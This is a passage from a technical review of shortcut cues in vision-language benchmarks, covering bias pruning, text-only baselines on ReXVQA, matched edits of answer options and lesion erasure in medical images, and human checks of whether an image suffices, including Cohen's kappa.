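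The effect also appears outside scanned rooms. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a VLM fine-tuned on questions about surgical images scored 79.4 on questions about the surgeon's action and 72.6 on the same questions without the images. On questions about the target of the action, its score fell from 52.6 with the images to 47.8 without them.

### Pruning and the random-removal control

Once each question has a bias score, the designer can remove the worst ones with Iterative Bias Pruning. This method removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats until it reaches a set number of removals or no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

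The designer needs to recompute the scores as questions are removed, because each removal changes the patterns in the rest. Suppose that 53 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2" and 23 have the answer "3", roughly as in VSI-Bench. If the designer removes every "2" in one pass, "3" becomes the answer to 23 of the remaining 47 questions, or 49%, which makes it almost as common as "2" was.

As with B-Clean, choosing which questions to remove can artificially lower a model's scores. Brown and colleagues therefore also track the gap between scores with and without the video, and compare each pruned set with sets of the same size made by removing questions at random. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench.

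| How the questions were chosen | Share removed | Gap between scores with and without video | Gap after random removal at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Iterative pruning, numerical and multiple-choice questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Filters written by hand for each question type | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

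Pruning within question types beats random removal by about two points, and the handwritten filters beat it by about four. The milder version of pruning had no measurable effect. On MMMU, where there were few shortcuts to find, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the largest gains. The gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals.

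### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues used the handwritten filters to make the set they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased. The filters use only statistics of the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions and leave 2,362.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
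|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

On the debiased set, the fine-tuned model's blind score falls by 12.7 points and its score with the video by 8.4, so the gap between them widens by 4.3 points. This is an improvement, but fine-tuning still adds 11.7 points to the blind score on that set, two thirds of the 17.4 it adds to the score with the video. Among the seven models that Brown and colleagues compared, the gap grew by more than three points only for the two that started with the highest blind scores.

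They list several limits of their own:

- Random folds can put questions about the same room in both the training and the held-out part. Keeping each room in one fold lowers the forest's score from 43.0 to 38.8 and Qwen2-7B's gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what the probes learn isn't specific to a room.
- The filters changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones, so easy questions went from 22% of that category to 55%.
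- They did not run TsT again on the pruned set, which may have new patterns. If a filter removes the beds that are close to the average length, for example, a model could learn to avoid the average.

The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. Qwen2-7B picked 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the forest picked 1,000, but they had only 68 in common, when about 39 would be expected by chance. One reason may be that Brown and colleagues ranked Qwen2-7B's questions by gain and the forest's by bias score. Qwen2-7B can presumably estimate the length of a dishwasher before any training on the benchmark, so a question about it has a high bias score but a small gain. Qwen2-7B removed 0.4% of the object-size questions, compared with 31.2% for the forest. A designer who wants to catch both the answers a model can already guess and those it learns from the benchmark should rank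 by bias score.

Other researchers already use the debiased set as evidence that their models rely on vision. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models drop by only 6.3 points on it, from 62.7 to 56.4 and from 63.3 to 57.0. These drops are hard to interpret because, in Brown and colleagues' comparison, the five models without special spatial training lost between 2 and 7 points and the two with it lost about 8. *SpatialDuet* (2026) finds that its lead over another spatial model, Cambrian-S-3B, is about as large on 1,160 of the debiased questions as on its full VSI-Bench test split, and says that the shortcuts have been removed from the debiased questions. A blind score of 32.0 suggests that many remain. Both papers would make a stronger case by reporting their own models' blind scores on the debiased set.

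### Trained probes on other benchmarks

Probes can also find shortcuts in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trained probes on either the question text alone or the image alone, keeping all questions about one image in the same fold. In one existing benchmark, the text alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the designers had removed options to make questions unanswerable. In another, the image alone separated them perfectly, because the designers had masked parts of the pictures and the masks were recognisable. A blind test can't find this second kind of shortcut, because it leaves out the image.

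Both probes did no better than chance on the paper's own benchmark, VAD-R, but this is weaker support than it seems because VAD-R has only 300 questions for a probe to learn from.

### A text-only model that read no X-rays

One result from a trained probe is about chest X-rays. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports without seeing the images. MedGemma, the best of the eight VLMs tested, scored 83.24%, and the general-purpose models scored 67% or less. Three radiology residents answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%.

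Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions it did better than every frontier VLM in their comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training.

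In an expert review of the benchmark, radiologists checked 200 questions against the images and found one mismatch, but a question that matches its image may still be answerable without it. Asadi and colleagues do not identify the cues that their model used. Some may come from the questions about absent findings, which make up more than a third of the benchmark. Radiology reports routinely rule out the same few conditions, and a model trained on thousands of questions based on such reports could learn which ones. Phi-3.5, a weak model that scored 47.5% overall, scored 79.5% on these questions with the images.

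The result implies that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA from the text of the questions alone, so a top score is not evidence that a model can read X-rays. This applies most strongly to models trained on ReXVQA's public questions, with or without the images, because they could have learned the same cues.

It implies much less about models that have not trained on those questions. They would have to get the cues from somewhere else, and most of them evidently picked up few. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.3% with the images, far below what the text alone allows. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from another collection of chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although two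 VLMs with the images did worse. The comparison with the residents is also uneven, since none of them had studied 100,000 questions of the same kind with the answers.

Asadi and colleagues recommend private benchmarks because public questions end up in training data. Private questions would protect against memorised answers but wouldn't have helped here, because the text-only model was also evaluated on ReXVQA's private test set, whose questions came from the same pipeline as the public ones.

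## Experiments that edit the cue out of the item

To test whether a VLM relies on a textual cue when it also has the image, an experimenter can remove the cue from the items, leave the rest unchanged and compare accuracy on the two versions.

Suppose an item shows a chest X-ray and asks for the diagnosis. The options are "Asthma", "COPD", "Pneumonia" and "Tension pneumothorax". The last is correct and also the longest, a common fault in multiple-choice tests because writers take more care to make the correct answer precise. An editor can spell out "COPD" as "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease", which makes a wrong option the longest without changing the image, the question, the correct answer or the medical meaning of any option. If accuracy is lower on the edited versions across many items, the models were using length.

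A matched repair edits the cue out of an item and compares a model's accuracy on the original and edited versions. This is stronger evidence that models use a cue than finding the cue in a benchmark, because models may ignore it. It also avoids comparing different items, which may differ in difficulty. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found arrows, circles and other added marks in 4,970 of 13,940 medical images, but editing such marks out of 200 items lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 0.05 points. The main risk is that the edit changes something besides the cue, such as how plausible a wrong option is.

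### Six medical datasets under four inputs

Wang and colleagues audited 7,706 multiple-choice items from six medical datasets, including image questions from the medical journals JAMA and NEJM. They gave 13 configurations of open models different parts of each item. Random guessing would score 22.1%.

| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
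| Image, question and options | 62.6% |

Without the image, the models on average keep 79% of their above-chance accuracy. GPT-5.4, which was not included in this average, scores 73.3% with the image, 11.7 points higher than without it.

The options alone raise accuracy 7.6 points above guessing. A small model trained on options from the same datasets, similar to the probes in the previous section, scored 38.1% on held-out items. It scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, one of the six datasets, where guessing would score 20%.

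### Repairing the answer options

For the matched repairs, GPT-5.4 wrote minimal edits that kept the question, the image and the correct answer. The edits targeted three cues:

- **Length.** The correct option is longer than all the others. The edit lengthens one or two wrong options.
- **Spatial wording.** Only the correct option has a phrase about a location, source, route or similar detail. The edit usually gives wrong options a similar form, or rewords the correct one.
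- **Absolute wording.** Wrong options contain words such as "only", "never" or "all", which make them easy to reject. The edit softens or replaces those words.

Seventeen model configurations answered every original and every edited item 20 times.

| Cue removed | Pairs | Change in accuracy, all models | Change in accuracy, GPT-5.4 | Change in choice of edited wrong options | Change in choice of other wrong options |
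|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 306 | −6.58 | −1.8 | +9.47 | −2.87 |
| Spatial wording | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 | +2.63 | −0.69 |
| Absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 | +4.07 | −1.46 |

All figures are percentage points. The last two columns for spatial wording come from the 46 pairs in which the edit changed only wrong options.

The last two columns show that after GPT-5.4's edits, the models chose the edited options more often and the other wrong options less often. If the edits had lowered accuracy only by making items more confusing, the extra errors would have spread over all the wrong options. In the length repairs, the edited options gained 9.47 points, about 6.6 from the correct option and the rest from unedited wrong options.

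The length repair reverses the cue instead of just removing it, so a model that tends to choose the longest option gets help from the original item but is misled by the edited one. The 6.58 points therefore overstate how much the cue helped compared with a neutral item whose options are equally long. Wang and colleagues also shortened the correct option and showed the models only the options. The models then chose it 6.79 points less often, although it was still the longest option in 235 of the 306 pairs. Some of that drop may come from lost detail in the answer.

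The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller than the effect on the repaired items, because the correct option is uniquely the longest in only 21.6% of the audited items. If the score on all those items fell by 6.58 points, the overall score would fall by 1.4 points. The correct option is uniquely the longest in 38.5% of MedThinkVQA's items but only 14.8% of those in MedXpertQA-MM, another dataset in the audit, although both have five options per item.

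GPT-5.4, the most accurate model tested, lost little accuracy, and the uncertainty interval includes zero for all three cues. The form of the answer options may therefore matter less as models improve. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, and the pattern is less consistent among the open models. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, for example, lost 9.3 points on the length repairs, more than the smaller versions did.

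Medical experts reviewed 150 of the option repairs. They judged 142 valid and had minor concerns about the other eight. They rated the cue as fully reduced in 91 and partly reduced in 57.

### When the wrong options identify the question

The wrong options can themselves be a cue. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Many of these questions are little more than "What is the diagnosis?". Without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

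They then replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20%. One plausible reason is that the original five options together identified a published question, which the model may have seen in training. Another is that question writers choose wrong options that resemble the correct one, so the correct option tends to have the most in common with the others.

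When GPT-5 was given the image, the edit raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because an unrelated disease is easy to rule out by looking. It removed the leakage, but also most of the difficulty. A better replacement would be a disease that looks similar, but finding one takes medical knowledge.

### Text and marks inside the picture

Blind tests miss answers printed inside the image. Wang and colleagues found images with visible text in 4,122 items. In 172 of them, the text overlapped with the correct answer, and GPT-5.4 judged that it revealed or strongly suggested the answer in 65. Those 65 items are less than 1% of the audit, so they have little effect on overall scores, but scores on them are a poor measure of medical skill.

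An editor could remove the text safely in only 15 of the 65 items, and 14 of those repairs passed automatic checks. In one item, the correct answer is a twisted left fallopian tube and the image has the label "Left fallopian tube". Removing the label also removed the pointer lines that showed where to look. Another item asks about a foreign object in an abdominal X-ray, a filter that catches blood clots in a large vein. The question is meant to test whether a model recognises the filter's shape, but the brand name is visible in the image, so a model that knows the brand could answer by reading it. One model answered correctly with the image and wrongly without it. This doesn't show whether it used the shape or the name, because removing the image removed both.

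Arrows and circles are easier to edit out. Wang and colleagues used an image model to fill in the marked pixels, and a program pasted the result back into the original so that nothing outside the marks changed. They tried this on 370 items, and 200 passed their checks. Accuracy then fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but hardly at all for GPT-5.4 and MedGemma-27B.

They also had GPT-5.4 read the models' explanations and count how often the explanation used the mark and the answer changed from right to wrong after the edit. The share was 16.6% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, and 1.7% for MedGemma-27B. These figures are less informative than the accuracy changes because they ignore answers that changed from wrong to right. A model whose answers vary somewhat between runs will produce changes in both directions even if it doesn't use the mark.

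### When a patient's age is evidence and when it is a cue

Patient details are harder to classify than arrows. Suppose an item shows an X-ray of a painful hip and gives the patient's age as 6. The correct answer is Perthes disease, a childhood disorder in which part of the hip bone loses its blood supply. If the other options are diseases of old age, the age alone determines the answer. If they are other childhood hip disorders, the age doesn't rule any of them out, and the model has to read the X-ray. The age is medical evidence that a doctor would use in both cases. It is a shortcut only in the first, and only if the item is meant to test reading the image.

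The same reasoning applies to a patient's sex or a device in the picture. A chest tube may be what the question is about, but a device can also give away the answer. In one MedXpertQA-MM item, the task is to choose which of five radiographs best shows a genetic bone disorder. The correct radiograph contains a metal rod from an operation. When Qwen3-VL received the radiographs without the question, it chose the correct one and mentioned the rod. Of 1,347 items with possible device cues, GPT-5.4 judged 9 to be clear shortcuts and 48 borderline. Wang and colleagues recommend removing the clear cases, since painting a rod out of a bone would change the medical image.

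One experiment deleted or neutralised patient details such as ethnicity, occupation or housing in 302 items where the answer didn't depend on them. Average accuracy fell by 1.29 points for the Qwen3.5 models and changed by less than 0.3 points for the three other model families. MedGemma's explanations mentioned these details most often, yet its accuracy did not fall, so a detail appearing in a model's explanation is poor evidence that the model's answer depends on it.

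Adding a detail can still mislead a model on particular items. GPT-5.4-mini, answering without the image, correctly diagnosed a parasitic liver cyst. When the researchers added that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, its answer changed to a different parasitic disease, and its explanation was that Spanish speakers often come from regions where that disease is common. The researchers selected this example and a few others because the effect was strong, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

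### Erasing the evidence

The opposite edit keeps the cues and removes the evidence. If the model still gives the same answer, something other than the evidence supports it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) did this with 219 images of tumours, polyps and other lesions. In one version, a program filled in the lesion to match its surroundings. In a control version, the same program filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Wang and colleagues had no such control for their arrow edits, so traces of editing could account for part of those changes.

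Nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered 82.9% to 88.8% of the questions correctly when the lesion was visible. After the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. The main measure is the share of erased images where a model no longer reports the lesion, minus the same share for control images. A model that responds only to the lesion scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47.

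A blind test would have missed this, because when Gurram and colleagues asked the same questions about a plain grey image, none of the nine models reported a finding and all of them asked for a better image. The reports therefore came from something in the erased images, possibly the surrounding tissue, an instrument in the frame or part of the lesion that the program left behind.

Leftover traces explain some of the reports of erased findings. Two specialists, who didn't know which images were edited, accepted 20 of 36 erasures as free of the finding. The models reported the finding 64.6% of the time on the other 16 images and 43.3% of the time on the 20 accepted ones (uncertainty range 31.7% to 56.1%), so leftover traces can't be the whole explanation. In colonoscopy images, the models reported erased polyps about twice as often when asked about any abnormality as when asked specifically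 about a polyp, though a "yes" to the general question can be correct if the image shows something else abnormal.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They conclude that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But 51.7% is far above the 20% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 must have based its answer on the new image in many cases. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

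### A cleaned subset that scores below chance

Wang and colleagues built a cleaned benchmark, also called MedQA-MM, from three of the six datasets. They kept 1,000 of 4,432 items after scoring them for difficulty and dependence on the image, filtering or repairing shortcuts, and removing the clear device cases.

| Input | All six datasets | Cleaned subset |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |
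| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |

The 5.2% is too low to be the result of thorough cleaning. If the text contained no clues to the answer, a model without the image would have to guess, and guessing scores 20% to 26% on the three source datasets. To score 5.2%, the models must pick wrong options more often than chance.

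The repairs can't account for much of this drop. At most 287 of the 508 published option repairs come from the three source datasets. Even if all 287 repaired items were in the subset and accuracy on them fell by 6.58 points, the average would fall by less than 2 points. Refusals may contribute, since unreadable answers count as wrong. Selection is the most likely main cause. Scoring items for difficulty and dependence on the image, like the B-Clean filter, favours items that models answer wrongly from the text. These include items whose text points to a common disease while the image shows a rarer one.

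This also makes the image look more useful than it is. Accuracy rises from 5.2% without the image to 26.6% with the full prompt, which is barely above chance. An uninformative image would raise accuracy to at least 20% if it caused the models to guess again.

The question text normally helps a great deal but slightly hurts performance on the cleaned subset. Wang and colleagues found that in 32 of 300 wrong answers, the text had overridden decisive evidence in the image. In a separate review of 70 errors, medical experts attributed 29 to faults in the item or its data, more than to any other cause. These 70 errors may not be representative, but filters like B-Clean also tend to keep faulty items.

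Models from families not used in the selection would give a fairer estimate of the cues left in the text. If they scored near 20% without the image, the text would be free of cues and the 5.2% would be an artefact of selection, while a score well above 20% would mean that cues remain. Testing a random sample of 1,000 items from the same three datasets would also show how much of the drop in with-image scores comes from choosing hard items.

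### New questions about the same image

Editing an existing item limits how much can change. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* instead keeps 540 images from 21 public benchmarks fixed and varies the questions. Each image keeps its original question and gets four new ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro: a harder rewrite of the original, one written from the image alone, and two built from smaller questions about details of the picture (one of these two also drew on the original question).

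| Version of the question | Average accuracy of 11 VLMs | Similarity to the original (1 to 5) | Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | Answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | – | 2.50 | – |
| From chat-style sub-questions and the original | 44.8% | 3.16 | 3.77 | 11.9% |
| From sub-questions written in one pass | 40.6% | 2.83 | 3.64 | 11.7% |
| Rewrite of the original | 33.0% | 1.86 | 3.76 | 21.9% |
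| From the image alone | 25.0% | 1.31 | 4.07 | 42.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated similarity and difficulty. The version written from the image alone was the hardest for every model, from Phi-4 Multimodal (10.0%) to Qwen3.5-9B (42.0%).

The study interprets this as evidence that models lean on the text, because the new questions contain fewer clues to the answer, but its own blind test points to a different explanation. Without the image, six open models answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly, so the originals had little leakage to remove. The same models, again without the image, scored 2% to 4% on the version written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell by 4.8 points without the image and by 27.3 points with it.

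Most of the drop must therefore come from harder questions. The new versions ask about different things and have different answers, so they aren't paraphrases. Familiarity may also contribute, because models may have seen the original questions with their images during training. A controlled test of phrasing would reword a question several times while keeping the same answer, as a matched repair does.

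Adding the image raises scores by 34 to 61 points on the original questions and by 7 to 38 points on the questions written from the image alone, so by this measure the original questions test vision better. Both sets were hard to answer without the image, but many of the new questions were too hard for these models even with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new questions, and people had to correct 231 of its 540 answers to them, so it often misread the images too.

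## Checks by people that the image is enough

Even with the cues removed from an item's text, its image may not contain enough information to answer the question. A person still has to check that it does, especially when the question comes from data that the tested model never receives.

The questions in VSI-Bench come from complete 3D scans, but many models receive only 16, 32 or 64 frames of each video, which may not be enough to answer them. *ReVSI* counted the questions that are still answerable from those frames, meaning that the objects they ask about are visible.

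| Question type | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which objects appear | 37% | 63% | 79% |
| Which object is nearest | 55% | 80% | 92% |
| Direction of an object | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Distance between objects | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Size of an object | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Number of objects | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| All six types | 71% | 88% | 94% |

With 16 frames, more than a quarter of the questions are about something the model can't see. Missing frames can also make the keyed answer wrong. At 16 frames, 95% of the counting questions are answerable, but the keyed count is right for only 77% of them, because some of the chairs or lamps appear only in frames the model didn't get. A model that correctly counts what it sees loses points on the rest.

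*ReVSI* has a separate set of questions for each number of frames. A program accepts an object as visible if it fills more than 5% of at least one frame, and people judge the remaining objects by eye. The researchers, who specialise in 3D vision, did the annotation themselves, and people checked every question.

### Answering without the key

The most direct check is to give people the same input as the model and compare their answers with the answer key. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* for a benchmark of questions that should be easy for anyone, some with images and some without. For each of 315 questions, four people who had not written or reviewed it answered with pen and paper, without search engines, calculators or AI. Another person then decided whether each wrong answer came from the solver's mistake or a flaw in the question. Kelly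 and colleagues kept the 251 questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly.

A later audit removed 115 of those 251 because they were ambiguous, had wrong answer keys or grading problems, or had reworded versions that changed the task. The four solvers never saw the reworded versions, so they couldn't have caught the changes to the task. Ambiguous questions can also pass this check, because all four people may happen to read a question the way its writer did.

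People can also match the keyed answer by luck, especially when there are few options. If the image doesn't settle a question and four people guess at random, at least three of them will match the keyed answer 31% of the time with two options and 5% of the time with four.

*AgentVidBench* (2026), a set of 100 questions about videos, makes lucky guesses unlikely by giving each question 26 options. Five researchers wrote the questions, and two who hadn't written a given question answered it without seeing the key. They flagged 22 questions, which led to one replacement and to corrections of seven wrong keys that the questions' writers had missed. The researchers also clarified the wording of 23 questions.

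Other benchmarks differ in who answers the questions. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about streaming video, gives each item to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's notes, and two senior researchers return to the video when the reviewers disagree. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), ordinary people answer the same question text as the models. The benchmark drops questions that need specialist knowledge, and revises or removes those that people answer inaccurately, inconsistently or too slowly.

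### Judging with the key in view

Many designers show reviewers the answer marked correct and ask whether the image supports it. For *VISTAQA* (2026), 12 experts checked that each question was clearly worded and answerable from the image alone, and that its answer was correct. A second person reviewed each item. In a 2026 benchmark of evidence sufficiency in driving, people review only the borderline cases and check whether the observations support each piece of evidence the answer requires.

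Knowing the answer makes it easier to find support for it. Suppose a video shows a blurred figure near two doors, and the question is which door the man used. A reviewer who has read "the left one" may see him leaning left. *VirtueBench* (2026) is open to this bias because its annotators see the answer for the full video and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers while deciding whether a sample of the video's frames still contains the answer. They must also give the time of the evidence, which offers some protection.

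Reviewers who see the answer key can still be strict. In *WikiVQABench* (2026), they rejected 2,025 of 2,369 items (85.5%). But this benchmark tests knowledge from outside the image, so being answerable from the image alone was a reason to reject an item. A high rejection rate is evidence that the image is enough only if the reviewers were checking for that.

### BOP-Refer's two rounds

The VLMs that wrote BOP-Refer's phrases had measurements that the tested models don't get. Hodan and colleagues told these VLMs what the tested models would see and asked for phrases that pick out exactly the intended objects.

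In the first round, Claude Opus 4.7, which had written none of the phrases, checked 21,190 candidates for the test set against 14 criteria and rejected any that failed at least one. It passed 62.3% overall, with rates ranging from 49% on two datasets of industrial parts to 71% on YCB-V, a dataset of everyday objects. The most common faults were phrases that fit several objects (27.7% of rejections) and phrases that located the target by an unclear or distant landmark (25.2%).

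Claude had the writers' measurements as well as the photograph, and one criterion required it to judge spatial claims by the measurements alone. So a phrase supported only by the measurements, like "the mug farther from the camera" in the first section, would pass that criterion. A separate criterion on ambiguity could catch the phrase if Claude judged it from the picture.

In the second round, 25 people inspected 3,347 photographs with their surviving phrases. A red box marked each target.

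| Reviewers' decision | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least one phrase as written | 2,714 | 81% |
| Rewrote a phrase and kept it | 356 | 11% |
| Dropped the photograph | 277 | 8% |

They dropped a photograph only when rewording the phrase could not fix the problem, usually because the target was almost completely hidden, a few pixels across, or too dark or blurred to identify. After further trimming for variety, the test set has one phrase for each of 1,400 photographs.

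The red boxes show reviewers the answer. A reviewer who reads "the mug with the chipped handle" beside a boxed mug will look for the chip there and may not check the other mugs. Hiding the boxes and asking the reviewer to click on the target would be a stronger test. The models' results are somewhat reassuring because Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were not shown the red boxes, and their 2D boxes missed only 1% to 2% of the targets. But GPT-6 Astra often returns extra boxes, which makes a miss less likely.

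The review also covers only half of the 3D task. It establishes which object the phrase refers to, but rewriting the phrase can't resolve the ambiguity between size and distance.

Simple rules can remove some hidden or ambiguous targets before anyone reviews them. They apply the same criteria to thousands of items, but catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. *R3D* (2026), which has questions about distances and volumes in recordings from wearable cameras, keeps only objects that don't move, have a unique name and are clearly visible in several frames. *ReVSI* drops questions about the nearest object when the distances differ by less than 0.3 m, and excludes questions about counting shoes. Xi and colleagues combined a model's check with manual inspection to remove such cases from Metric-Bench.

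### Pointing to the evidence

People can also mark the part of the image or video that is enough to answer the question. *EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) introduced the temporal certificate for this purpose. A certificate is the smallest set of clips that is both necessary and sufficient to convince a person who hasn't watched the rest of the video that the keyed answer is correct. If the question is whether a cook salted the soup twice, the certificate might be four seconds near the start and six near the end, for a certificate length of 10 seconds.

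EgoSchema needed a human check because language models wrote its questions from people's written descriptions of three-minute videos, without access to the videos. Reviewers confirmed that the marked answer was right, that the four other options were wrong, and that the certificate, the minimum footage a person must watch to verify the answer, was at least 30 seconds long. The first round removed 75% to 80% of the questions, and more than 97% of the rest passed a second round. In a sample of 100 questions, the median certificate length was about 100 seconds.

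A certificate is meant to convince someone who already knows the answer, and confirming a known answer is easier than finding it. People who answered EgoSchema's questions without the answer key and without constraints were right 75.0% of the time, although reviewers had approved the questions in two rounds. Difficulty and inattention may explain all of the errors, but some answers in the key may look right only to people who have been told them.

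Later benchmarks test the marked evidence more strictly. In *TRACE* (2026), annotators watch each interval that a model has proposed, correct its boundaries and reject questions whose intervals don't show the evidence. A person and a model then try each question with one interval left out at a time. The question stays only if both judge that none of these incomplete sets is enough to answer it. The average question has 3.4 intervals of 16.2 seconds, about 55 seconds of a seven-minute video. The leave-one-out test shows that every interval is necessary, but only the annotators' inspection supports the claim that they are sufficient together. For still images, *VISTAQA*'s reviewers check that the marked region covers everything relevant and nothing else.

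Replacing the person with a model changes what a certificate measures. *Neptune* (2024) recorded how many frames a model needed to answer correctly. The average for EgoSchema was 1.6 frames, while people had needed close to 100 seconds of video. The model only had to pick the right option, which it could do by guessing well, whereas the human verifiers had to be convinced that the answer was correct. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) also has two models test both necessity and sufficiency.

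Evidence can also be partial. For *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators sorted 1,721 questions about short videos into three groups using the video alone. The video was enough to answer 661 of them and had nothing relevant to 631. For the other 429, the answer isn't visible but a clue narrows it to a few candidates. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. Annotators recorded the clue for each of these 429 questions so that another viewer could verify it. A reviewer who can only choose "enough" or "not enough" would misclassify a quarter of the 1,721 questions.

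### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Designers often report how often two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most items pass, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer accepts an item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge whether the image is enough for 100 items in each of two benchmarks.

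| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most items pass | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Half the items pass | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the first benchmark, each reviewer accepts 95 items, so p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. They agree on 90% of the items, but they never reject the same one. The 90% agreement is not evidence that the check works, because the reviewers have no shared idea of what a bad item is. If both reviewers accept everything, p_o and p_e are both 1 and kappa is undefined.

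Published figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, reviewers who judged whether a model's proposed answer was correct agreed 98.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic like kappa that allows the number of reviewers to vary, was 0.86. In *GeoPID*, two annotation runs agreed on only 87% of items, but kappa was 0.80. The 11-point difference in raw agreement shrinks after correcting for chance, which alone would produce about 88% agreement in the first case and 35% in the second. Zhang and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 57 of 60 questions. The three groups in the full set are similar in size, so kappa would be about 0.92 if the 60 questions had the same mix.

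Kappa measures whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two reviewers who see the same proposed answer, or the same red box, may make the same mistake, and neither kappa nor alpha corrects for that. Kappa is also unstable when bad items are rare, because it then depends on a handful of rejections. A benchmark designer could add some items with the evidence deliberately removed and count how many each reviewer catches.

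### What a human score can prove

Researchers often cite a high human score as evidence that a benchmark's images are enough to answer its questions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for human scores in the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks. It found none in 52, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. One report gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

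Both details matter. Kang and colleagues took 960 items from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two options and varied how people saw them.

| How long people saw the image | When they saw the question | Accuracy | Average agreement with the other participants (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% | 0.51 |
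| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% | 0.63 |

On RealWorldQA, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Thirteen of the 20 VLMs scored higher than the people in the first row, and six scored higher than those in the last row.

A low human score can mean that an item is hard, that it is unanswerable, or that the participants couldn't see it properly. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured 60.6% at best, on a sample where guessing would score 50%. They showed the images at most 6.7 inches wide, without zoom. On one V\* item, 13 of 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any condition. The image evidently contained the answer, so dropping every item that people failed would have removed a good one. QuantiPhy's participants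 were similarly limited because they could only jump to whole seconds of very short videos.

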